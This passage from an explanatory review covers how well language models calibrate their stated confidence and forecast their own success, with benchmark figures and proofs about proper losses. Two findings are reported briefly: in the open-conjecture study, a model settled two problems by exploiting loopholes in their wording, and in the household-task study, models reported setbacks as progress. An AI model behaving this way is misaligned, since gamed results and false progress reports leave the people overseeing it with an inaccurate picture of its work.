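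The questions with a one-year margin were the hardest. On these, the models gave their guesses an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true chance of being right was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Stated confidence therefore rose by 46 points between the two margins, too little to match the 82-point rise in the true chance.

Michael and colleagues measured how well each model adjusted its confidence to harder questions by calculating how much its overconfidence rose with difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a coefficient of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of 0.996. Its stated confidence averaged about 80% and barely changed with difficulty. The coefficient was 0.604 for GPT-4o and only 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1.

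### Reasoning models and chat models

The makers of five models in the study, including DeepSeek-R1, market them as reasoning models, meaning that they work through a problem at length before answering. On LifeEval, these five had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models, and an average hard-easy coefficient of 0.168, compared with 0.732. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The chat models also rounded more, stating a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, compared with 61% for the reasoning models.

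Some of this advantage may come from memory. The life tables are public, and three of the reasoning models often used specific figures from them. A second model, used as a judge, found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 50% of those from o3. The difference remained among answers that showed no such knowledge, with an average ECE of 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models. But only 35 to 45 of the 751 answers from each of those three models were in this group. In practice, the comparison therefore depends on two Claude models, which had ECEs of 0.037 and 0.071, compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o, a chat model.

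The difference between reasoning and chat models is also much smaller on other questions. Averaging the published figures gives ECEs of 0.10 for reasoning models and 0.12 for chat models on BoolQ, 0.14 and 0.16 on the reading test, and 0.06 and 0.07 on SciQ. On the reading test, o3 had one of the highest ECEs, 0.22, because it was right 98% of the time but stated 76% confidence. The reasoning models in the study are also newer and often larger than the chat models, so the comparison can't show that reasoning itself improves calibration.

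*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by running OpenAI's GPT-5 at three settings for the amount of reasoning. The Brier score was 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high one. Raising the setting from low to standard seems to have helped, but raising it further did not, although the scores varied by about 0.01 from run to run.

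### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have reported since the 1970s that people are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard-easy effect. The effect appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. This statistical explanation is simpler than supposing that models picked up a quirk of human psychology from human writing.

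Suppose a model can't tell hard questions from easy ones. It gets 50% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones right, and it states 70% confidence every time. Over an equal mix of the two it is perfectly calibrated. But the same model will be overconfident by 20 points on a test with only hard questions, and underconfident by 20 points on a test with only easy ones.

Most models can tell hard from easy to some extent. A simple formula for this is

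confidence = m + b × (t − m)

where t is the true chance of being right, m is the level at which confidence and accuracy agree, and b is how strongly confidence responds to the true chance. Subtracting t from both sides gives

overconfidence = (1 − b) × (m − t)

The relationship between a model's average confidence and its accuracy can be described by a straight line with slope b, where m is the accuracy at which the two are equal. If b is 1, confidence matches accuracy at every level of difficulty. If b is below 1, the model is overconfident on questions hard enough that its accuracy is below m, and underconfident on easier ones. A line fitted to the hardest and easiest levels of LifeEval has a b of 0.56 and an m of about 66%.

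A model with imperfect information about a question's difficulty should have a b below 1, because the best estimate of its accuracy on that question lies somewhere between what the apparent difficulty suggests and its usual accuracy. The hard-easy effect alone therefore doesn't prove that a model handles uncertainty badly.

A lack of information about difficulty doesn't fully explain the results. It is a weak explanation for LifeEval, where the question states whether the guess must be within one year or twenty. Models that made nearly optimal guesses could have worked out that a one-year margin gave them about a one-in-ten chance of being right, and DeepSeek-R1 came close to doing so.

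The formula also doesn't explain the value of m. If m were 66% for every kind of question, the models should have been underconfident by about 7 points on BoolQ, where they were right 82% of the time, but they were overconfident by more than 10 points. Something about true-or-false trivia other than general difficulty must therefore raise confidence or lower accuracy. Michael and colleagues suggest that part of the remaining overconfidence comes from a model failing to detect that it lacks relevant facts. Such gaps would lower accuracy without lowering confidence.

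### Larger gaps on unfamiliar reasoning problems

The largest gaps come from questions that models often get wrong but that don't look hard. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 yes-or-no problems from facts in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. A program combined the facts using rules such as negation (if someone was born in a city, it is false that they were not born there) and transitivity (if A is part of B and B is part of C, then A is part of C). Although the facts are public, the answers are unlikely to be in a model's training data because the combinations are new.

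| Model | Right | Stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 points |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 points |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 points |

Four of the five models stated almost the same confidence, although their accuracy differed by up to 38 points, so the ranking by overconfidence mostly reflects accuracy. GPT-3.5 did worse than chance on yes-or-no questions, which suggests that the problems systematically misled it. The program that generated the problems comes from earlier work on detecting false statements by language models, so these gaps may not be typical of everyday questions.

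Within each model, answers with higher stated confidence were right more often, but confidence varied less than accuracy did. GPT-4o's answers were right about 80% of the time when the stated confidence was 100%, but only about 54% of the time when it was 90%. Accuracy thus fell by about 2.6 points for each one-point drop in confidence, and for o1 it fell by 2.8.

This slope helps to distinguish two faults. Adding random noise to the formula for confidence above gives

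slope of accuracy against confidence = b × V / (b² × V + N)

where V is the variance of the true chance across questions and N is the variance of the noise. If confidence responds fully to difficulty (b = 1) but is noisy, the slope is below 1. If it has no noise but responds too weakly, the slope is 1/b, which is above 1. With b at 0.4, for example, the slope is 2.5. In GPT-4o and o1, weak response outweighed noise. The remedy for that is to stretch the scale, whereas a model whose confidence is mostly noise needs a better signal.

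People show the opposite pattern. Sun and colleagues gave a subset of 2,000 problems to participants from an online panel, who were right 66% of the time and stated an average confidence of 70%, with a slope of about 0.5. When participants were completely sure, they were right 81% of the time, which made them about as overconfident as GPT-4o, but they were slightly underconfident when they stated 50%. They stated exactly 50% for nearly 35% of their answers, so they were much more willing than the models to say that they didn't know. An earlier comparison, *GRACE* (2025), used quiz questions that reveal their clues one at a time. Top human teams were also more accurate and better calibrated than the models in that comparison, even as further clues made the questions easier.

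In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues let participants revise their answers after seeing one from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points, but participants' confidence rose more, so their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points if they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 if they also saw its confidence. Showing the model's confidence produced no significant further gain in accuracy.

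### Tests built from questions that models failed

Many widely quoted figures on overconfidence come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test whose questions were selected in a way that makes overconfidence more likely to appear. It contains 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Each expert had to try a question on several leading models before submitting it, and the organisers rejected it if the models could answer it. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed this check, and human reviewers then chose among them.

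Keeping only the questions that a model got wrong can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right. On the 200 questions it got wrong, its confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is zero, so it looks overconfident by 80 percentage points. The filter also selects against other models to the extent that they fail on the same questions, and different models tend to share some failures. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested one model from each of six companies on finance questions and found an average correlation between their results of 0.43 with the original grading and 0.21 with a revised one.

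The exam reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which differs from ECE. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of mathematical proofs that uses the same measure, gives the formula:

error = √( Σ (share of answers in the bin) × (accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin)² )

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the root-mean-square error is never smaller than ECE with the same bins. If two equal bins have gaps of 20 points and zero, ECE is 0.10 and the root-mean-square error is 0.14. Like ECE, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. At launch, however, the models were clearly overconfident, because a model that is right 5% of the time can't be underconfident by more than 5 points on average.

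When *Humanity's Last Exam* launched, eight models scored between 2.7% and 13.4% on it, with calibration errors of 73 to 89 points. The errors have since fallen. The last dated update on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam is from September 2026. The top model there answered 54.8% of questions correctly, with a calibration error of 39 points. The second answered 46.5% correctly, with an error of 20 points. The other errors listed among the top twelve range from 38 to 57 points.

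Much of this improvement comes from higher accuracy, because a model that is always certain has a calibration error equal to its error rate. The last column of the table gives each model's error rate for comparison. The first four rows are from the launch and the others are from 2026.

| Model | Right | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97.3 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92.0 |
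| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73 | 91.5 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 80 | 86.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 63.8 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51 | 53.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's error is 38 points lower than GPT-4o's but still close to that of a model that is always certain. GPT-5.4 Pro and the unnamed model with an error of 20 are much further from that level. These later models weren't available when the organisers filtered the questions, so selection affects them only through the errors they share with older models. Selection can't easily explain why two models with almost the same accuracy have errors of 20 and 51.

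Mistakes in the answer key also raise the measured error, because a confident correct answer then counts as a confident wrong one. According to the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The organisers partly replicated this finding and have since corrected questions on a rolling basis.

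Phan and colleagues interpret the high calibration errors as a sign of hallucination, the confident invention of false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model can have one without the other. A model that always gives a false answer with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, and a model that always gives a right answer with 0% confidence has an error of 100%. The exam's figures are informative about how overconfident a model is when people ask it questions beyond its knowledge, but they are a poor guide to how overconfident it is on the questions most people ask.

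### Newer models

The best recent models can be fairly well calibrated on questions that were not chosen because models get them wrong. The *Confidence Bench* study used 200 private multiple-choice questions, which ffrench-Constant wrote by hand so that no model could have seen them in training. A quarter were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it, a quarter were precise calculations, and a quarter asked for particular words in well-known books. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times.

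The main measure was the Brier score. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the best score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation, had the worst, 0.367. It was right 55% of the time, but nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%, and its ECE was 0.344.

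Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable questions, the better models typically stated 25% confidence, the correct figure for a pure guess, but were right more often than that. The wrong options may have been less plausible than intended, or the models may have had useful background knowledge that their confidence didn't reflect.

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had slightly better Brier scores than the human tester, who scored 0.105. This is weak evidence that the models do better, because the tester was a single volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, and the difference of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between runs of the same model. The volunteer had a lower ECE than any model, at 0.053.

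ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models are better calibrated, because the larger model of each generation had the better Brier score. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.149 against 0.183) but a worse ECE (0.141 against 0.110), so the result doesn't show that size improves calibration.

In September 2026 Sánchez tested models on work closer to that of a financial analyst. Each model answered 41 questions three times each by searching a folder of invented company documents. In one condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to all 123 of its answers in the easier condition and to 118 in the harder one. Its confidence in these answers averaged about 98%, but only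 about 82% of them were right.

Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated at the same level of confidence. When it gave at least 90% confidence, its confidence averaged 94.5% and its accuracy was 94.8% in the easier condition, compared with 93.5% and 88.9% in the harder one. It was less well calibrated between 80% and 89% confidence, where its accuracy was only about 65% in both conditions, although these results come from just 20 and 26 answers.

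The automatic grader probably exaggerated these gaps. It sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Accepting more such variants changed 46 results from wrong to right across the six models and two conditions, or about four per model in each condition. If these changes were spread evenly, they would remove about three of GPT-5.6 Sol's roughly 16 points of overconfidence. A broader regrading, which Sánchez describes as provisional, reduced the share of wrong answers with at least 80% confidence from 72% to about 50%. With only 41 questions, each model's accuracy is also uncertain by 7 or 8 points in either direction.

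### What is systematic and what varies

Sánchez also gave most of the models an easy quiz on reading charts. This table compares the two models' results on the quiz and the document search, and shows that their confidence depended little on the task. The document search figures cover all answers for which the model stated a number.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol: stated | Right | Claude Fable 5: stated | Right |
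|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart quiz | 97.9% | 97.1% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Search of relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Search of all documents | 97.7% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 80.5% |

From the easiest test to the hardest, accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points for Fable 5 and 18 for Sol, while each model's average confidence fell by about one point or less. On the quiz, Sol was calibrated and Fable 5 was underconfident by 8 points. Fable 5's better result on the documents therefore comes largely from its usual confidence of about 90%, which happened to suit the difficulty of those questions. Fable 5 did adjust its confidence somewhat to the difficulty of questions within a test. In the hardest condition, it gave six answers a confidence below 60%, and only one of them was right.

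This weak response to difficulty is the most consistent finding, since it appears in LifeEval, the Wikidata problems and the 2026 models. The problem varies in severity, and DeepSeek-R1 barely showed it on LifeEval. All of these studies used post-trained models, so they can't show whether base models have the same problem.

Average confidence differs between models even when their accuracy is nearly the same. On BoolQ, o3 was right 86% of the time with an average stated confidence of 83%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 85% of the time with an average of 99%. In *Confidence Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both right about 69% of the time, but their expected calibration errors were 0.096 and 0.198.

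A good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the best Brier score in *Confidence Bench*, with an ECE of 0.086. On the chart quiz, its stated confidence was 98% and its accuracy was 84%. On Humanity's Last Exam, its calibration error was almost as high as it would have been with 100% confidence in every answer.

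## Predicting success on tasks not yet attempted

A model can also estimate its chance of success before it starts a task. *CALIBER* (2026) treats this as a different judgement from confidence in a finished answer, because the model has only the question and no particular answer to judge. The right forecast is therefore the share of its possible attempts that would succeed. If it would solve a problem in three attempts out of ten, its forecast should be 30%. Older classifiers made no such forecasts, since they computed a label and its probability in a single step.

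### One hundred open conjectures

The hardest test of this ability used problems meant to have no known solution. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes with differential equations, in August. They asked for half to be little known and half moderately well known, and the model had to give itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving each one. Its estimates were between 50% and 99%. The same model family then worked on all 100 conjectures until 1 September, with web search, computing tools and several copies running in parallel. The researchers also had every solution written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

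Thirteen conjectures were excluded. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, including two solutions it had found while compiling the list. Three had no clear true-or-false answer. The model answered the last two only by exploiting gaps in their wording. In one, the wording unintentionally allowed a parameter to be zero, which made an equation hold automatically.

Of the remaining 87, the model solved nine, or 10.3%. Its forecasts averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions.

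| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved | Share solved | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% | 48 points |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% | 57 points |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% | 55 points |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% | 45 points |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% | 90 points |

Forecasts were too high in every band, and the ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time or the 0.09 from forecasting 10% every time.

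The forecasts did better at ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician who used the model only on those 17 would have needed about four attempts per solution, compared with nearly ten for the whole list, but would have missed five of the nine solutions.

This evidence of ranking ability is weak. If the forecasts had carried no information, at least four of the nine solved problems would still have ranked in the top 17 about 7% of the time. The problems were also not independent, because five of the nine belong to two groups of closely related conjectures, and a single line of argument settled each group. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such links, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the chance value of 0.5. They also don't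 report how much work went into each problem, so the model may have solved more of the problems it ranked highest because it spent longer on them.

The overconfidence is much too large for luck to explain, even allowing for links between the problems. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a promising reduction for a proof. For example, it gave an 85% chance to a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It reduced the question to the signs of two explicit quantities but never established those signs. The study covered only one model, and only forecasts of 50% or more.

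### The winner's curse

The model chose the problems it rated most highly, and some of those ratings must have been high by mistake. Choosing by a noisy estimate tends to select overestimates, an effect known as the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. The simplest example in *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

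Requiring a minimum score has the same effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change whose true effect is −1, measured with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The measurements are right on average, but those above zero, which make the change look useful, are too high by an average of about 1.53.

Selection can also make forecasts overconfident. Suppose a model considers 600 conjectures and has a 10% chance of solving each. It forecasts 60% for 100 of them and 0% for the other 500. Its average forecast is 10%, which is correct, but if it lists the 100 it rated most likely, it will solve only about ten of them and be overconfident by 50 points. In principle, selection could produce the whole gap that Khaitan and his co-authors measured.

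The model was miscalibrated at forecasts above 50%, and the selection of conjectures can't explain this. The conjectures were selected by forecast, and a calibrated model solves 60% of the problems to which it gives a 60% chance of success, whichever other problems it leaves out. Humanity's Last Exam selected questions by outcome, which could make a calibrated model look overconfident. The study can't show whether the model is overconfident about open conjectures in general, because its forecasts for the ones it rejected might have been too low.

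Noise is unlikely to explain a gap this large. If a forecaster is unbiased, its forecasts must average 10% on problems that it has a 10% chance of solving. Forecasts can't go below zero, so it can give 60% to at most one in six of these problems, and only if it gives 0% to all the others, even though they are equally hard.

Noise should also make the gap between the forecast and the share solved grow with the forecast, because the share solved then rises by less than one point for each point of forecast. Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for noise with Bayesian methods, which in the simplest case pull each estimate towards the average. For noise to explain an average forecast of 61.7% and a success rate of 10.3%, the share solved could rise by at most 0.17 points for each point of forecast. It should then rise from about 9% in the lowest band to no more than 14% in the 80–89% band. The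 actual shares were 5% and 38%, and overconfidence stayed near 50 points in all four bands with more than one problem. This looks more like a constant overestimate than noise, although the 80–89% band has only eight problems.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) offers a rough comparison with problems that people selected in advance. It tested several AI systems on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem, and the systems solved five. The fields, models and budgets differ, but this success rate of about 7% suggests that 10% is an ordinary result for open problems and that a forecast of 62% was unrealistic.

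### Forecasts on tasks that people chose

Large overconfidence also appears when models don't choose their own tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming jobs in real software projects. Agents are models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a file editor. For each task, the same underlying model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. For the first estimate, it could read the project's code but not run or change it.

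The table shows overconfidence in percentage points.

| Model | Tasks solved | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | +35 | +32 | +28 | +12 | +39 | +26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 | +65 | +58 | +45 | +55 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 | +31 | +10 | −10 | +34 | +20 |

Before attempting the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro put its chance of success at 99% on average. The tasks were hard, so the hard-easy effect may contribute to the gaps between predicted and actual success. The winner's curse can't explain these gaps because the models didn't choose their tasks.

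Confidence fell during the work by nearly the same amount in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the fall is weak evidence of learning. Opus 4.5 went from overconfident to underconfident while its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Its average forecast came close to its actual success rate during this shift, but its forecasts came to barely distinguish success from failure. Confidence was high again when the model reviewed the finished code. In all three models, the AUROC was slightly lower after the work than before it (0.58 against 0.62 for GPT-5.2 Codex), though 100 tasks are too few to establish the difference.

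Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in every model. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered confidence by about the same amount for working and broken code, so it didn't help identify which code worked. Mathematically rescaling the original forecasts calibrated them far better, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30. But the AUROC stays at 0.58, so the rescaled forecasts would still be a poor guide to which code to check.

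In an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models to forecast their success after each use of a tool on an easier set of programming jobs. All were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

Barkan and colleagues also tested how overconfidence affects a model's earnings. They offered each model nine contracts in a row to solve short programming tasks, with a gain of $1 for success and a loss of $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve about half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many at first, but it learned from its failures and by the fifth contract was accepting about half, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1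 hardly changed and roughly broke even. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own forecasts, so the losses came mainly from inaccurate forecasts.

Overconfidence varies widely between models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success on command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident by 38 and 41.

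How well models rank tasks by their chance of success also varies. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 100 household tasks in a simulated home, such as finding bread and eating it. Before starting, the models generally predicted almost complete success. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, but their final forecasts were still too high. Even so, their first forecasts had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.87, well above the figures for programming. Some of the initial optimism is understandable, because the simulator secretly interfered in about half of the runs, for example by making the agent drop an object. But the models often missed these setbacks or reported them as progress, and after false reports of progress they tended to become more confident of final success.

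### Where the forecasts go wrong

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a study of 14 current models, traces much of the error in their forecasts to conditions that the agents had not tested. It set 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Scores run from 0 for the starting solution to 100 for an estimate of the best attainable result. Agents had some cases to develop their work on, but the final score came from hidden ones. After each run, the same model read the log and forecast the hidden score.

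All 14 models forecast scores that were too high, by 21 points on average. The overestimates ranged from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. The models also gave intervals that should have contained the score 80% of the time, but the score fell inside them in only 55% of runs.

The models forecast that scores would be 5.5 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones, but the actual drop was 18 points. Even agents that had their score on the provided cases overestimated the hidden score by 18.5 points. In half of the runs the agent mentioned a risk that its work would not generalise, but the forecasts for those runs were just as far off. The tasks may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Cole and colleagues rejected any on which a leading agent scored well.

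The forecasts were still useful for choosing between attempts. Picking the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight gave 41% of the improvement of a perfect choice. As with the conjectures, the order of the forecasts was more accurate than their values.

These errors don't come from a general optimism about work. In *AgentTime* (2026), three models forecast how long 222 tasks would take them, and most of their forecasts were too long: 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for Claude Fable 5.1. People tend to underestimate how long their tasks will take. Each model's median forecast was 15 minutes, but Sol's median actual time was 6 minutes.

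Training can make a model's forecasts of its own success much more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on text-based household tasks. At every step the model stated its chance of finishing the task, and it earned more reward the closer this was to the final outcome, as measured by the Brier score. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without a loss in task success. The trained model could tell at its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed.

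## Next-token training and what a token likelihood measures

The models in the last two sections had all gone through post-training. Base models are often much better calibrated, partly because of the loss they train on. But their token likelihoods can still mislead anyone who treats them as the probability that an answer is true.

### Base models on multiple-choice questions

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) tested T5 and other models of the time on question answering and found that the probabilities they assigned to candidate answers matched their accuracy poorly, even where accuracy was high. Calibration improved when the researchers phrased each answer in several ways, which suggested that wording was part of the problem.

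Kadavath and colleagues got much better results in 2022 with larger models and a simpler format. They tested base models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on multiple-choice questions from large collections such as BIG Bench and MMLU. They labeled each option with a letter in the prompt and used the model's probability for that letter as the next token to measure its confidence in the option. The largest model was close to calibrated, even on LogiQA, a set of logic problems that were hard for the models, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

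Lettering the options makes predicting text and answering a question mostly the same task. Each answer is a single token, so it can be written in only one way. When a text contains a question, a list of options and the word "Answer", the next letter is usually the right one, so a model that predicts such text well also gives sensible probabilities to the answers. Without the list, Kadavath and colleagues would not expect calibrated probabilities, because the model would split probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

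Calibration improved with model size in almost every comparison, and it also improved when the prompt included five solved questions. But much of this improvement disappeared when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and even the largest model gave the new option too little probability. Including twenty solved questions didn't help. With "none of the above" as an option, a model has to judge whether each of the other options is right, rather than just compare them with each other.

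The 52-billion-parameter model did better when it judged one proposed answer at a time as true or false. It was well calibrated on these questions except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Judging its own answers was harder. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated, but with 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated. So even for base models, good calibration depended on a prompt that made the task clear.

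### Why log loss favours calibration

Log loss is a proper loss, so a model with the lowest possible loss would report the true probabilities. No real model achieves this, but calibration requires much less. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved that a model is calibrated if its loss can't be lowered just by relabelling its probabilities.

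Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to a group of answers and only 60% of them are right. Its average log loss for predicting whether these answers are right is

−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) = 0.696

If the model reported 60% for the same answers, the loss would be 0.673. A rule that turns 70% into 60% is enough to make this correction, without any new knowledge about the questions. A model that still has this error could therefore easily reduce its loss.

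The general statement concerns a model f that gives each case x a probability f(x) that a yes-or-no label y is "yes". For log loss, the Brier score or any other loss ℓ that has its minimum only at the true probability, f is perfectly calibrated if and only if

average of ℓ(y, f(x)) ≤ average of ℓ(y, κ(f(x))), for every function κ

where κ is any rule that replaces one probability with another. The proof is short. If the model is calibrated, then 70% of the cases with a prediction of 70% are "yes", and a proper loss is lowest at 70%, so no replacement can help. If the model isn't calibrated, replacing each prediction with the actual share of "yes" cases lowers the loss.

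Real models are at best nearly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also proved an approximate version. It uses the smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that needs no bins, and allows only gradual corrections, which treat similar probabilities similarly. For the Brier score,

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ largest possible reduction in the Brier score ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

A model that always assigns 70% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a smooth calibration error of 0.1, and the best correction lowers its Brier score by 0.01. If no gradual correction can lower a model's Brier score by more than 0.0025, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.05. A similar result holds for log loss.

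Temperature scaling is a correction of the same general kind. It greatly reduced the log loss of the 110-layer ResNet of 2017, which means the network still had room for a large, easy improvement.

Training on a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration, because a model may be unable to make the correction that would calibrate it. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. Half of the cases are "no" and are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and the other half are "yes" and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true chance of "yes" is therefore 0% to the left of −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% to the right of 1. An S-curve can't follow these steps. The one with the lowest log loss gives about 79% at 0.9, where the true chance is 50%, and about 83% at 1.1, where the true chance is 100%.

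A deep network can make a wider range of corrections, since a few extra layers can compute almost any gradual one. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that developers of leading networks would already have found such an improvement, or that ordinary training would find it without extra layers. They present both ideas as informal and call the second speculative. The argument concerns the loss on new data, not on the training data. The two losses are close for a language model that sees most of its text only about once, but they were far apart for the image classifiers of 2017.

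### From single probabilities to meanings

These results cover a model that gives one probability per case. A language model gives a probability to every possible reply, and many replies have the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues extended the argument to semantic confidence. For a question x, let p(z | x) be the probability of the reply z. The probability of a meaning k is

π(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all replies z that mean k

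The model's answer is the meaning with the highest probability, and that probability is its semantic confidence c. The model is semantically calibrated if, for every value of c, the fraction of answers with that confidence that are correct equals c.

Now consider a correction that looks only at c. It multiplies the probability of every reply with the top meaning by exp(τ(c)), where τ is any function with values between −1 and 1, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Write p_τ for the corrected model and y for the reference answer. The equivalence theorem states that a model is semantically calibrated if and only if

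average of −ln p(y | x) ≤ average of −ln p_τ(y | x), for every function τ

In words, a model's semantic confidence is calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its log loss.

In the earlier example, the model has a semantic confidence of 70% and is right 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of each wording of its top answer by 0.643 and rescaling lowers the confidence to 60%. The relative probabilities of the wordings stay the same, so the average log loss falls by 0.023, the same amount as before.

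The proof depends on the slope of the loss. If someone applies a correction with a small strength, the log loss changes at a rate equal to the average of

τ(c) × (c − share right at confidence c)

If the model is overconfident at some c, a negative τ there lowers the loss. The rate is zero for every τ only if confidence equals accuracy at every level. Because the loss is convex in the strength of the correction (its graph curves upwards), a correction that doesn't lower the loss at small strength can't lower it at a larger one.

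The equivalence is proved, but it doesn't show that any real base model meets the condition. For that, Nakkiran and colleagues make two conjectures. They assume that next-token training makes every correction the model could easily learn. Earlier theoretical work supports this only in part. It proves that corrections a smaller network could compute would not improve the best network of a slightly larger size.

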